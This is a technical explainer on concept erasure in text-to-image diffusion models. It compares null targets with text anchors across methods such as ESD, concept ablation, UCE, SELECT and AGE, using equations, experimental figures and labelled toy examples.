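# Replacing Unsafe Concepts with Safe Anchors in Diffusion Models: Text and Image Guidance for Concept Erasure

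## Background: text-to-image diffusion models and concept erasure

Text-to-image diffusion models generate pictures from written descriptions. Their developers train them on very large collections of captioned images from the web, so the models can draw whatever those images contain, including nudity, the styles of particular artists and the faces of public figures. Concept erasure techniques change a trained model's behaviour so that it no longer draws one chosen concept (the target concept) but still draws everything else.

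Much of the need for concept erasure comes from models that anyone can download. Stable Diffusion, the model behind most of this research, was released to the public on August 22, 2022 (Stability AI, *Celebrating one year(ish) of Stable Diffusion*). The release included a safety filter, but Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) point out in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that a user who has the code can switch it off. The other obvious remedy is to clean the training data, but retraining takes a lot of compute. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images and trained again, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues then ran both versions on the 4,703 prompts of a benchmark of inappropriate requests. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

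### How a latent diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and can turn a latent back into an image. A denoising network, of a type called a U-Net, generates images in this compressed space. Rombach and colleagues used compression because most of the data in a digital image describes detail that nobody perceives, and a network working on pixels has to process all of it. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also covers version 1.4, a 512 by 512 colour image becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, which is one forty-eighth as many numbers as in the original image.

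To train the U-Net, the developers take the latent of a real image, mix it with random noise, and have the network estimate the noise. The mixture at step $t$ is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $z_0$ is the clean latent and $\epsilon$ the noise. The value $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards zero as $t$ rises, so a late step is almost pure noise and an early one almost the clean picture. The network receives $z_t$, the step number and the caption, and its output is the noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $c$ for the encoded caption. Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and the noise that went in.

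Generation runs the process backwards, starting from a latent of pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the latent and a sampling rule removes some of it. After typically a few dozen steps, the autoencoder decodes the latent into an image. A random seed fixes the starting noise, so if the sampler adds no fresh noise, the same model, prompt and seed produce the same image. Researchers can therefore compare the images that the same prompt and seed produce before and after they edit the model.

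The prompt enters through a text encoder (in Stable Diffusion v1.4, the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions), which turns each word or word fragment into a vector. These vectors reach the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

with the queries $Q$ coming from the latent and the keys $K$ and values $V$ from the text; $d$ is the length of the vectors. At every position in the picture, the match between query and keys sets how much each word counts there, and the values carry what that word contributes. The remaining layers have no direct access to the text. They still help to form objects: Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars and found that self-attention, in which parts of the picture exchange information with one another, contributed to the car's features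 whether or not the prompt contained the word "car".

Left to itself, the network follows prompts rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the developers discard the condition at random for a fraction of the examples, 10% in the case of Stable Diffusion v1.4, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without a description. For a text model, "without" can mean an empty string in place of the caption, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains. At every step of generation the network then makes two predictions, which the sampler combines:

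$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. The difference in brackets is what the prompt adds to the prediction, and a guidance scale $\alpha$ above 1, commonly 7.5, amplifies it. The training objective of the best-known erasure method uses the same two predictions.

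### What erasure asks for, and three ways to attempt it

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, set two requirements for concept erasure. The edited model should have a small probability of producing the target concept on prompts that used to produce it, and it should behave like the original on unrelated inputs. These requirements conflict, since a strong edit also affects other concepts and a weak one leaves gaps that a cleverly worded prompt can exploit. Collateral damage is hardest to avoid among similar concepts. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) write in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* that removing one cartoon character should not damage the others, and removing one painter's style should not degrade related styles.

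Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sort the methods into fine-tuning, closed-form edits and intervention during generation. Fine-tuning continues the training of some or all of the weights. In its general form it minimises

$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_e,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_a,t)\big\|^2$$

Here $\theta^*$ is a frozen copy of the original model, $c_e$ is the embedding of the target concept, and $c_a$ is the embedding of the anchor, the concept that the edited model should produce instead. With "Van Gogh" as the target and "artist" as the anchor, a prompt for a Van Gogh painting should produce a generic one.

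A closed-form edit makes the same substitution without a training loop and takes far less computation than fine-tuning. It replaces the original cross-attention matrices, usually those that produce the keys and values. For each original matrix $W_0$, the new matrix $W$ is chosen so that $W c_e$ is close to $W_0 c_a$. This least-squares problem has a direct solution, and in practice the formula includes further terms that limit changes to the matrices' outputs for other concepts.

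The remaining family of methods leaves the weights unchanged and alters the prompt, the guidance or the network's internal signals during generation. CARE, the method of Upman and colleagues, takes a direction that represents the target concept and weakens the parts of it that a small set of concepts to be kept also use. It then subtracts the component along that direction from each value vector in cross-attention. Such interventions are quick to set up, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. The boundaries between the families are not firm. Farashah and colleagues, for example, class both closed-form edits and interventions during generation as "training-free".

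### Measures and the usual test model

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts that still produce the target concept after erasure, usually as judged by an automatic detector; lower is better. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the average and spread of features that an image-recognition network extracts from two sets of images, and a low value means the sets are statistically similar. The CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and a text. Researchers want it low when the text names the target concept and high for ordinary prompts.

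Two common scores measure consistency, which is how well the edited model's image keeps the layout, pose and detail of the original model's image from the same prompt and seed. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of two images patch by patch. It is 1 when the images are identical, but it drops even for small shifts that a viewer would hardly notice. DINO similarity compares features from DINO, a vision network trained without labels, so it depends more on the objects in an image and less on exact pixels.

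FID values from different papers are rarely comparable. Hong, Lee and Woo (2024), in *All but One*, generate pictures from the captions of COCO, a standard photo collection, and measure their distance from the real photographs. Upman and colleagues compute a separate FID for each concept that the edit should leave unchanged. Comparisons within one paper can still be informative. When Upman and colleagues erase the cartoon dog Snoopy, CARE lowers the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.51 to 19.42, and the older method MACE lowers it to 20.78. The two methods remove Snoopy to nearly the same degree, but the FID for pictures of Mickey Mouse is 4.43 with CARE and 118.01 with MACE.

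Upman and colleagues took the figures for MACE and the other older methods from an earlier evaluation, which they could do only because nearly everyone tests on the same model, Stable Diffusion v1.4. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* recommended these weights in 2022. They are old by 2026 standards, but Upman and colleagues ran all their experiments on them in July of that year. Farashah and colleagues add Stable Diffusion v3.5, where text and image share one attention mechanism instead of using separate cross-attention, so a method built around cross-attention cannot be applied to it unchanged.

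### Erased Stable Diffusion and the null target

Gandikota and colleagues named their 2023 method Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It is a fine-tuning method that needs no images, only a short text naming the target concept. Its training goal is

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_e,t) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_e,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big]$$

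The left side is the edited model's noise prediction when the prompt names the target concept. The first term after the arrow is the original model's prediction for the same noisy latent with an empty prompt. The bracketed term is the change in the original model's prediction when the prompt names the concept, and $\eta$ sets how much of that change to subtract. Training minimises the squared distance between the two sides, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the full loss. *CRCE* (2025) classes ESD as self-distillation because the frozen original model supplies all the predictions on the right, so a copy of the model learns from the original with the concept's influence reversed.

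The formula follows from a statement about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues want the edited model to produce an image $x$ with probability proportional to

$$\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c_e \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

so that an image becomes less likely the more clearly it shows the concept. By Bayes' rule, $P(c_e \mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x \mid c_e)/P(x)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

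$$\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,\big[\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c_e) - \nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)\big]$$

A diffusion model's noise prediction estimates such a gradient, up to a scaling factor. Replacing each gradient with the matching noise prediction gives the ESD goal.

In each training step, the edited model partly denoises random noise under a prompt for the target concept. The frozen original model then makes two predictions for the partly denoised latent, one with the concept prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the update moves the edited model's prediction towards a combination of the two. Gandikota and colleagues run 1,000 such steps, each on a single latent.

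ESD maps a concept exactly to the empty prompt only when $\eta$ is zero, although later authors describe the empty prompt as its target, the null target. Safe self-Distillation Diffusion, a successor that Hong and colleagues describe, does map the concept directly to the empty prompt. ESD's training target is the classifier-free guidance formula with $-\eta$ in place of $\alpha$. At the default $\eta = 1$, the edited model's prediction for the concept therefore lies on the opposite side of the empty-prompt prediction from the original model's, at the same distance. Guidance at generation time then amplifies this difference. If training succeeded perfectly and left the edited model's empty-prompt prediction unchanged, prompting for the target concept at a guidance scale of 7.5 would steer the picture away from the concept as strongly as the original model would have steered towards it. The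 objective does not specify what the picture should contain instead.

Results depend on which weights training changes. Gandikota and colleagues distinguish ESD-x, which changes only the cross-attention layers, from ESD-u, which changes only the other layers. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-x removes his style when the prompt names him and hardly affects other painters' styles, whereas ESD-u removes traces of it from many artists' styles. For nudity they prefer ESD-u, because many prompts that produce nude images don't mention nudity.

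### Objections to the null target

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argue that mapping erased concepts to a fixed target such as the empty prompt ignores how concepts relate to one another. They reason that turning "English springer" into "dog" should take a smaller change to the weights than mapping it to the empty prompt. To measure the side effects of using the empty prompt, they took 25 object classes in five groups (dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment), erased one class at a time, generated 500 images for every class and counted how many an image classifier still recognised. Erasing "English springer" brought its own count to zero. Recognition of the other dog breeds also dropped considerably, while most of the unrelated classes were unaffected. The exceptions were "bell cote" and "oboe", which the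 original model drew recognisably only about 60% of the time and which became less recognisable whichever class was erased.

A well-chosen related concept reduced this local damage, but Bui and colleagues saw it with every destination they tried, so the empty prompt cannot be its only cause. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, apply the argument to the case that matters most in practice, writing that mapping "nudity" to the empty prompt disrupts "person". That is plausible, but the 25 classes can't test it directly because none of them is a person. Bui and colleagues saw little effect on those classes when they erased "nudity".

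The other complaint is that erasure changes the rest of the scene. Hong and colleagues treat the original model as the reference and count any change beyond the erased concept as a fault. ESD does badly by that standard. After the removal of nudity, they report an SSIM of 0.231 for ESD and 0.309 for Safe self-Distillation Diffusion, against 0.657 for concept ablation, which maps the target concept to a broader one, and 0.762 for their own method. But the two methods that kept more of the scene also kept much of the nudity. In the same table, the original model has a nudity score of 0.69, which ESD reduces to 0.04 and Safe self-Distillation Diffusion to 0.05, while concept ablation reduces it only to 0.45 and the method of Hong and colleagues to 0.33. Some of these two methods' advantage in SSIM probably comes from having changed less.

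Kim and colleagues attribute the loss of the scene to the empty prompt, which they say lacks structural information, so that mapping a concept to it discards layout and fine detail. This claim is too strong, because the empty-prompt prediction $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)$ also depends on the noisy latent $z_t$. In ESD's training, that latent comes from a partly completed generation prompted with the target concept. In later steps, when less noise remains, the latent contains a figure in a certain pose against a certain background, and even a prediction made without text has to fit that picture. Near the start of generation, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is close to zero and the latent holds hardly any layout for the network to use. The null target is therefore weakest in the early steps, and at every step it lacks a description of the replacement. If the latent contains a half-formed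 nude figure, the empty prompt does not specify whether the finished picture should show a clothed person, an empty room or a blur.

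## Redirecting a concept to a safe one named in words

Unlike a null target, a text anchor is a word or phrase that names what the edited model should draw instead of the target concept. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) let the user choose any anchor that is broader than the target concept or similar to it. To remove Grumpy Cat, a scowling cat famous from internet jokes, the user might choose "cat", and a prompt for Grumpy Cat should then produce an ordinary cat. Researchers can redirect a model to the anchor by fine-tuning or with a closed-form edit.

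### Matching noise predictions

Kumari and colleagues first made a small training set with the original model. For Grumpy Cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing the word "cat" and generated 1,000 pictures of ordinary cats from them. Each training example contains a picture, its prompt, and a copy of the prompt with "cat" changed to "Grumpy Cat". For an artist's style, they started with prompts for generic paintings and appended a phrase such as "in the style of Van Gogh".

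In each training step, they add noise to the picture and run the network on the result twice, once with each prompt. The loss is

$$w_t\,\big\|\,\mathrm{sg}\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_a,t)\big]-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_e,t)\,\big\|$$

where $c_a$ is the anchor prompt, $c_e$ the target prompt, and $w_t$ a weight that depends on the noise level. The symbol sg means "stop gradient": the optimiser treats the anchor prediction as a constant, so training moves the target prediction towards it and never the reverse. In the full derivation, the anchor prediction comes from a frozen copy of the original model. Kumari and colleagues use the network in training for both predictions, which saves memory, and assume that its behaviour on the anchor hardly changes. To help keep it stable, they add the ordinary training loss on cat pictures with cat prompts. They need this term because "Grumpy Cat" contains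 the word "cat", so an edit to the longer phrase can spill over into the shorter one.

They also tried a simpler variant, which pairs the ordinary cat pictures with the Grumpy Cat prompts and continues normal training on these mismatched pairs. It learned more slowly and was never clearly better, so they kept the version that matches predictions. An edit takes about five minutes. The same method works when the anchor is a paraphrase. Stable Diffusion reproduces some of its training images almost exactly when a prompt repeats their captions. Using reworded captions as anchors reduced the average share of near-copies for eight such images from 60.1% to 0.3%.

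The edit depends heavily on the wording of the training prompts. When Kumari and colleagues changed only the text embedding, a small spelling mistake in the name brought the target back. Changing the cross-attention weights made the erasure more robust to misspellings. But after they erased Van Gogh, a request for a "starry night painting" still produced his picture, and they had to erase the title separately.

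Another limit is that every noisy latent in this training starts as an image of the anchor, whereas ESD starts from a partly generated image of the target. The network is therefore never trained to turn a partly generated Grumpy Cat into an ordinary cat. This matters little if the edit takes effect from the first step of generation, because no partly generated Grumpy Cat then appears. Kumari and colleagues also tested a version trained on target images. It was marginally better for styles and could remove famous paintings requested by title, but it was worse for characters and other specific subjects.

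Nudity is harder for concept ablation to remove. Bui and colleagues generated images from the 4,703 inappropriate prompts previously used for ESD and found exposed body parts in 9.27% of the images after concept ablation, compared with 2.36% after ESD. Hong and colleagues also reported a weak result for concept ablation.

### Rewriting the cross-attention weights

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which requires no training. UCE builds on an earlier method called TIME, which was designed to change a model's defaults for details that a prompt leaves open. For example, Stable Diffusion usually draws red roses when the prompt doesn't give a color. To make blue the default, TIME takes "a pack of roses" as the source and "a pack of blue roses" as the destination, and changes the key and value matrices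 of cross-attention so that the first phrase produces nearly the same output as the second. A penalty on the total change to each matrix limits side effects, but it protects all concepts equally, so an edit that makes doctors female may do the same to teachers.

UCE replaces this general penalty with a list of concepts to preserve. Let $E$ be the set of concepts to edit, $P$ the set to preserve, $W_0$ an original key or value matrix, and $c_i^*$ the embedding of the anchor for concept $c_i$. The new matrix $W$ minimises

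$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\big\|Wc_i-W_0c_i^*\big\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\big\|Wc_j-W_0c_j\big\|^2$$

The first sum asks each target to produce its anchor's output, and the second asks each preserved concept to produce the output it had before. Since the expression is quadratic in $W$, setting its derivative to zero gives a linear equation with the solution

$$W=\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}W_0c_i^*c_i^T+\sum_{c_j\in P}W_0c_jc_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}c_ic_i^T+\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

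When a name consists of several word fragments, Gandikota and colleagues align its last fragment with the anchor's last fragment. The whole edit takes less than a minute.

The inverse exists only if the listed concepts span the whole embedding space, which a short list cannot do. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which extends UCE to produce sparse matrices, includes a third term in the objective that guarantees the inverse exists. The formula also does not determine which anchor to use. Gandikota and colleagues map artists' names to "art" but "nudity" to the empty prompt, so for nudity their method still uses the null target.

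UCE erased single objects well. Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase ten ImageNet classes, such as "church" and "French horn", one at a time and without a list of concepts to preserve. Before erasure, a classifier recognized the classes 78.2% of the time on average. After erasure, it recognized the erased class 2.6% of the time, while recognition of the other nine rose slightly to 79.8%. With ESD, the corresponding figures were 12.6% and 63.2%. UCE was weaker on nudity, reducing detections by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD.

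Results conflict on how much erasing many concepts at once damages the rest of the model. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists and preserved the other 900 on their list, the FID on ordinary captions rose only from 14.49 to 15.09. At 500 artists it rose to 72.40. When Bui and colleagues erased five of the ten object classes together, the classifier's top five guesses included the correct class for only 49.5% of images of the remaining five, down from 97.6%. When they erased 25 classes, the model could draw almost none of the others. The long list of preserved artists probably explains part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because Gandikota and colleagues also erased all ten object classes together, and the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only from 31.32 to 31.02.

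UCE is still a standard baseline. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes UCE because it needs no retraining and works on any architecture that applies linear projections in cross-attention.

### An illustration of the closed-form edit

Embeddings of only two numbers are enough to show why the position of the anchor matters. The values here are invented. Let the old matrix be the identity, so that every concept's output equals its embedding. The target is $e=(1,0)$, the one preserved concept is $p=(0,1)$, and a neighbour of the target, which is on neither list, is $n=(0.8,0.6)$. Because $e$ and $p$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the matrix in the second bracket of the solution is the identity, and for an anchor $a$ the formula reduces to

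$$W=a\,e^T+p\,p^T$$

The edit changes the neighbour's output from $0.8e+0.6p$ to $0.8a+0.6p$. The difference is $0.8(a-e)$, so the neighbour moves by 0.8 times the distance from the target to the anchor.

| Anchor | Distance from target | Movement of neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.63 | 0.51 |

The factor 0.8 is the neighbour's overlap with the target. A concept with no overlap, such as $p$, doesn't move, whichever anchor is used. The damage to a neighbour therefore depends on how close it is to the target and how far the anchor is from the target. Using the target itself as the anchor would cause no damage because it would erase nothing.

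In the last row, the anchor and the neighbour are the same vector, and it still moves by 0.51. Using a concept as the anchor does not protect it, so the user has to add it to the preserved list as well. Even then, $n$ cannot be fully preserved in this example, because it is a mixture of $e$ and $p$, and their outputs determine its output. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves more room to satisfy several constraints at once.

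The effect can also differ between the two directions. If the user erases $n$ instead and still preserves $p$, the same formula moves $e$ by 1.25 times the distance from $n$ to the anchor.

The zero vector in the first row only stands for a distant destination, since the real empty prompt has its own embedding. Moving a vector by a given amount also doesn't always damage a picture by the same amount. Measuring that damage requires erasing concepts in a real model and looking at the images it generates.

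### Seven destinations for the same concept

Bui and colleagues did this with the same 25 object classes they had used to measure the effects of the empty prompt. To form the groups, they used the original model to generate 500 pictures of each of five starting classes, then checked which other classes appeared among an image classifier's ten best guesses. For pictures of English springers, Clumber spaniel appeared 315 times and border collie 39 times, so the group contains both close and more distant relatives. After each edit, a picture counted as a success if the classifier's top five guesses included the right class.

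When concepts were redirected to the empty prompt, the damage was local and asymmetric. Erasing one class could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh or guns had little effect on the 25 classes.

They then chose one class from each group and erased it seven times, with a different destination each time: a synonym, two related concepts, a general term for the group, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. They found synonyms with ChatGPT, a thesaurus and image search, and kept a synonym only if the classifier assigned its pictures to the original class more than half the time. The synonyms they kept included "chapel" for "church" and "trash truck" for "garbage truck".

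Synonyms did the least damage to other classes but were also the worst at erasing the target. The two unrelated concepts harmed other classes about as much as the empty prompt did, so giving the anchor a definite meaning is not enough to protect them. Among the anchors that were not synonyms, close relatives of the target, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck", preserved the other classes best in all five groups. This is the pattern we would expect from the two-number example.

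General terms worked less well as replacements than one might expect. Replacing "English springer" with "dog" still made the model worse at generating other breeds. Erasure was also slightly weaker when "garbage truck" was replaced with "truck", "French horn" with "musical instrument horn" and "cassette player" with "audio device". Bui and colleagues report scores of 83%, 91% and 78% for these three edits. They call the shortfall small, so the scores probably measure the drop in recognition, with complete erasure close to 100%. The classifier may account for some of the shortfall, since it must choose among fixed classes and may well include "garbage truck" in its guesses for any large truck.

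This finding goes against the usual advice to pick a broader concept, and against the view of Kumari and colleagues that their method is robust to the choice of anchor. They tested alternative anchors only for Grumpy Cat, replacing "cat" with "British shorthair cat" or "Felidae", the cat family. All three anchors are cats, so the test could not show what happens with a more distant concept.

Bui and colleagues repeated the experiment on version 2 of Stable Diffusion and found much the same. This time "bell cote" and "projector" suffered whichever class was erased, and these were again classes that the unedited model drew poorly. Concepts that a model draws poorly therefore seem vulnerable even when the erased concept is unrelated to them.

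### Why some concepts tolerate a poor anchor

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SELECT*, looked inside the model for reasons why the same anchor works for one concept and fails for another. They used SPEED, another closed-form method, to erase about 100 objects, 100 celebrities and 100 artists' styles, one at a time. For each concept they copied a single cross-attention unit from the edited model into the original and measured how far the response to the concept fell. Repeating this for all 16 units gives each unit $u$ a share $p(u)$ of the total effect. They summarise the shares as

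$$D=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\sum_u p(u)\log p(u)\big)}{16}$$

The numerator is an effective number of units. $D$ ranges from 1/16, when one unit produces the whole effect, to 1, when all 16 contribute equally. Celebrities averaged 0.229, or about four units, and the most important unit alone accounted for 72% of the effect. Objects averaged 0.633 and styles 0.658, or about ten units each.

They next erased each concept with seven kinds of anchor, from concepts at the same level to unrelated words and the empty prompt, and counted an anchor as a failure if it lowered the response by less than 0.035. The failure rate was 3% for celebrities, 11% for objects and 35% for styles. Within each category, concepts that depended on more units tended to have more failures and to be erased less completely, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that concepts spread over many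 units are more sensitive to the choice of anchor, and that no single fixed anchor works for them all.

The comparison between categories is weaker than it looks because the categories seem to be scored on different scales. The published averages imply an original response of about 0.95 for celebrities and about 0.3 for objects and styles. The first looks like a detection rate and the second like a raw CLIP similarity, which stays well above zero even for an unrelated picture. A fixed threshold of 0.035 is much harder to reach on the second scale. Because the scores are averaged over anchors, a concept that resists every anchor equally would also score as "sensitive". The correlations within categories avoid the problem of scale, but they are moderate.

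### Five kinds of anchor under one algorithm

Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct, controlled test of which words to choose. They erased ten targets, including "cat", "Pikachu", "Eiffel Tower", "ambulance" and "knife", and varied only the anchor. For each target, they used six "sibling exclusive" anchors, which belong to the same parent category as the target but lack its defining features, and two anchors of every other kind.

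Suppression in the table is what share of the original response to the target disappeared. Damage is the share lost for other concepts, first for close neighbours of the target and then for a broad pool.

| Kind of anchor | Example for "cat" | Suppression | Damage to neighbours | Damage to broad pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping with target | kitten | 0.042 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Visually similar | tiger | 0.101 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
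| Generic or empty | animal, empty prompt | 0.129 | 0.026 | 0.015 |
| Sibling exclusive | rabbit | 0.155 | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| Unrelated | chair | 0.253 | 0.045 | 0.025 |

The suppression values are small, probably because they too measure CLIP similarity, which can fall only modestly even when a concept is erased. In a later experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an edit that reduced the recognition of cats from 100% to zero lowered the CLIP score by only 24%, from 27.73 to 21.01. On that scale, the unrelated anchors come close to full erasure, while the overlapping ones have little effect.

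Sibling anchors suppress the target more than generic or empty anchors do, with slightly less damage to neighbouring concepts. Unrelated anchors remove more of the target than siblings but do about twice the damage, while overlapping and visually similar anchors do less damage but leave more of the target in place. The ratio of damage to suppression is lowest for siblings, at 0.15, modestly below the 0.18 for unrelated anchors. It is about 0.20 for visually similar and generic anchors and 0.33 for overlapping ones.

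To express the balance in one number, Zhang and colleagues define a trade-off score:

$$\min\!\Big(\frac{S}{\tau},\,1\Big)\,(1-D)$$

Here $S$ is the suppression, $\tau$ is the threshold for sufficient erasure, and $D$ is now the combined damage to other concepts rather than the measure of spread. Stronger erasure raises the score until suppression reaches the threshold, after which only reducing the damage raises it. Siblings had the highest average score across the ten targets.

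A variant of the score used in the object experiments shows how the scoring works. $S$ is the share of pictures in which a classifier no longer recognises the target, and $\tau$ is 80% of the best $S$ among the edits compared (with a floor of 0.05). With the empty prompt as the anchor, the classifier still recognised a cat in 85% of pictures, so $S$ was 0.15. The best edit removed every cat, so $\tau$ is 0.8 and the first factor is about 0.19. Recognition was 99.4% for neighbouring concepts and 96.6% for unrelated ones. The two shortfalls add up to a damage of 0.04, so the score is $0.19\times0.96$, or 0.18. The empty prompt scored badly because it hardly erased anything, even though it did almost no harm to other concepts.

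The threshold makes this variant lenient. If the best edit removes the target from every picture, an edit that leaves it in a fifth of them still gets the full erasure score. That may be acceptable for cats, but few people would accept it for nudity. The score also depends on which edits the researchers include in the comparison.

The kinds of anchor are also hard to separate. Zhang and colleagues list "dachshund" as visually similar to "corgi", and "beagle" as its sibling, but their object experiments use "dachshund" as the sibling anchor for "corgi". They also count "elephant" as a sibling of "cat", although few people would call the two closely related. Both this test and that of Bui and colleagues favour a concept near the target that a viewer would not mistake for it, but neither gives an exact threshold for "near".

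### Customary anchors and what they leave open

Many edits still use stock phrases. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier methods commonly redirect nudity to the empty prompt, "person" or "person in clothes". They use "a person wearing clothes" for nudity in their own comparisons, "a person" for every celebrity, "art" for every style and "ground" for every object.

For erasing nudity, SPEED clearly works better with "a person wearing clothes" as the target than with an empty prompt. On a set of inappropriate prompts, the original model produced 647 detections of body parts, including feet and armpits. SPEED reduced the number to 265 with the empty prompt and to 75 with the phrase. The phrase also did less harm to other images, with an FID on ordinary captions of 25.77 compared with 40.85 for the empty prompt.

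"Ground" is a much worse anchor. Across nine objects, SPEED left the target recognisable in 45.9% of pictures with the empty prompt and in 35.6% with "ground". Results varied widely between objects. With the empty prompt, pigs were still recognisable in 1.5% of pictures and dogs in 97.5%.

The editing method matters at least as much as the wording of the anchor. When both methods used "a person" as the anchor, a celebrity detector still identified the erased celebrity in 24.2% of pictures after SPEED and in 2.5% after MACE, which trains a small adapter for each concept and merges the adapters in closed form. MACE's stronger erasure also worsened its pictures of the celebrities it was meant to keep. The detector recognised 79.0% of those, compared with 89.3% after SPEED.

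Even an anchor that erases well describes very little of a picture. "A person wearing clothes" leaves open the person's pose, the type of clothes, the lighting and the background. The rest of the user's prompt can specify some of these details, because the substitution affects only the target concept. When Kumari and colleagues erase Van Gogh's style, a request for olive trees in that style still produces olive trees. The model fills in unspecified details according to its own biases, which can be strong. Gandikota and colleagues found that only 6% of its pictures for "CEO" showed women, and that "successful person" produced men in 88 of 100 pictures, compared with half for "person".

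A longer anchor phrase specifies more of the image, but it also adds content that nobody requested. Zhang and colleagues consider "people in clothes" too weak to neutralise nudity and use anchors such as "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves". This phrase specifies the clothing but also adds an occupation and possibly a garden, and it leaves the pose and lighting unspecified.

Suppose the original model draws a nude figure lying on a sofa beside a window. A clothed person on the same sofa fits the anchor, and so does a clothed person standing in a street. Neither the loss of Kumari and colleagues nor the UCE formula contains a term that favours the first over the second. This is a serious gap if the new picture should stay consistent with the original.

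## Choosing the text anchor automatically

The tests described so far favour an anchor that is close to the target concept without being a synonym for it. Finding such anchors by hand is feasible for a few concepts but difficult for hundreds, and two methods automate the search. Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), from Bui and colleagues, searches for the anchor while it trains the model. SELECT, from Zhang and colleagues, uses language models to pick the anchor before editing starts.

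### How AGE searches

AGE trains the model with this objective:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{c_a}\;\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_e,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_a,t)\big\|^2+\lambda\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_a,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_a,t)\big\|^2$$

The first term is the distance between the edited model's prediction for the target $c_e$ and the original model's prediction for the anchor $c_a$. The second term, scaled by $\lambda$, measures how much editing has changed the prediction for the anchor. Each training step first changes the anchor to increase the sum, then updates the model's weights to reduce it.

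The search looks for the anchor with the highest loss because each term is meant to select for one of the two properties that a good anchor needs. If the anchor is a synonym, such as "chapel" for "church", the original model makes almost the same prediction for both words, so the first term starts out small and the search passes over the synonym. The second term is large for concepts that the edit has already disturbed. Bui and colleagues had found that damage concentrates around the target, so a large second term suggests a close neighbour. The next weight update then reduces this damage, so the anchor also serves as the concept to preserve.

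For synonyms, though, the two terms oppose each other. An edit that removes churches also disturbs chapels, so the second term is large for "chapel" too. The invented numbers below show how much the result can depend on $\lambda$.

| Candidate anchor for "church" | First term | Second term | Sum at λ = 0.5 | Sum at λ = 1 | Sum at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chapel | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
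| monastery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| golf ball | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The search picks the golf ball at the lowest setting, the monastery at the middle one and the chapel at the highest. Bui and colleagues use a $\lambda$ of 1. When they varied it between 0.01 and 2, higher values weakened erasure and improved preservation. A drift towards synonyms would have this effect, but so would the extra weight on preservation, even without any drift.

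Both terms also change during training. Before the first update, the edited and original models are identical, so the second term is zero for every word and the first term favours the word that differs most from the target. Later, the edited model's prediction for the target has moved towards earlier anchors, and the first term favours words that differ from those. AGE therefore trains the model on a changing series of anchors, and the user cannot tell in advance what will replace the target.

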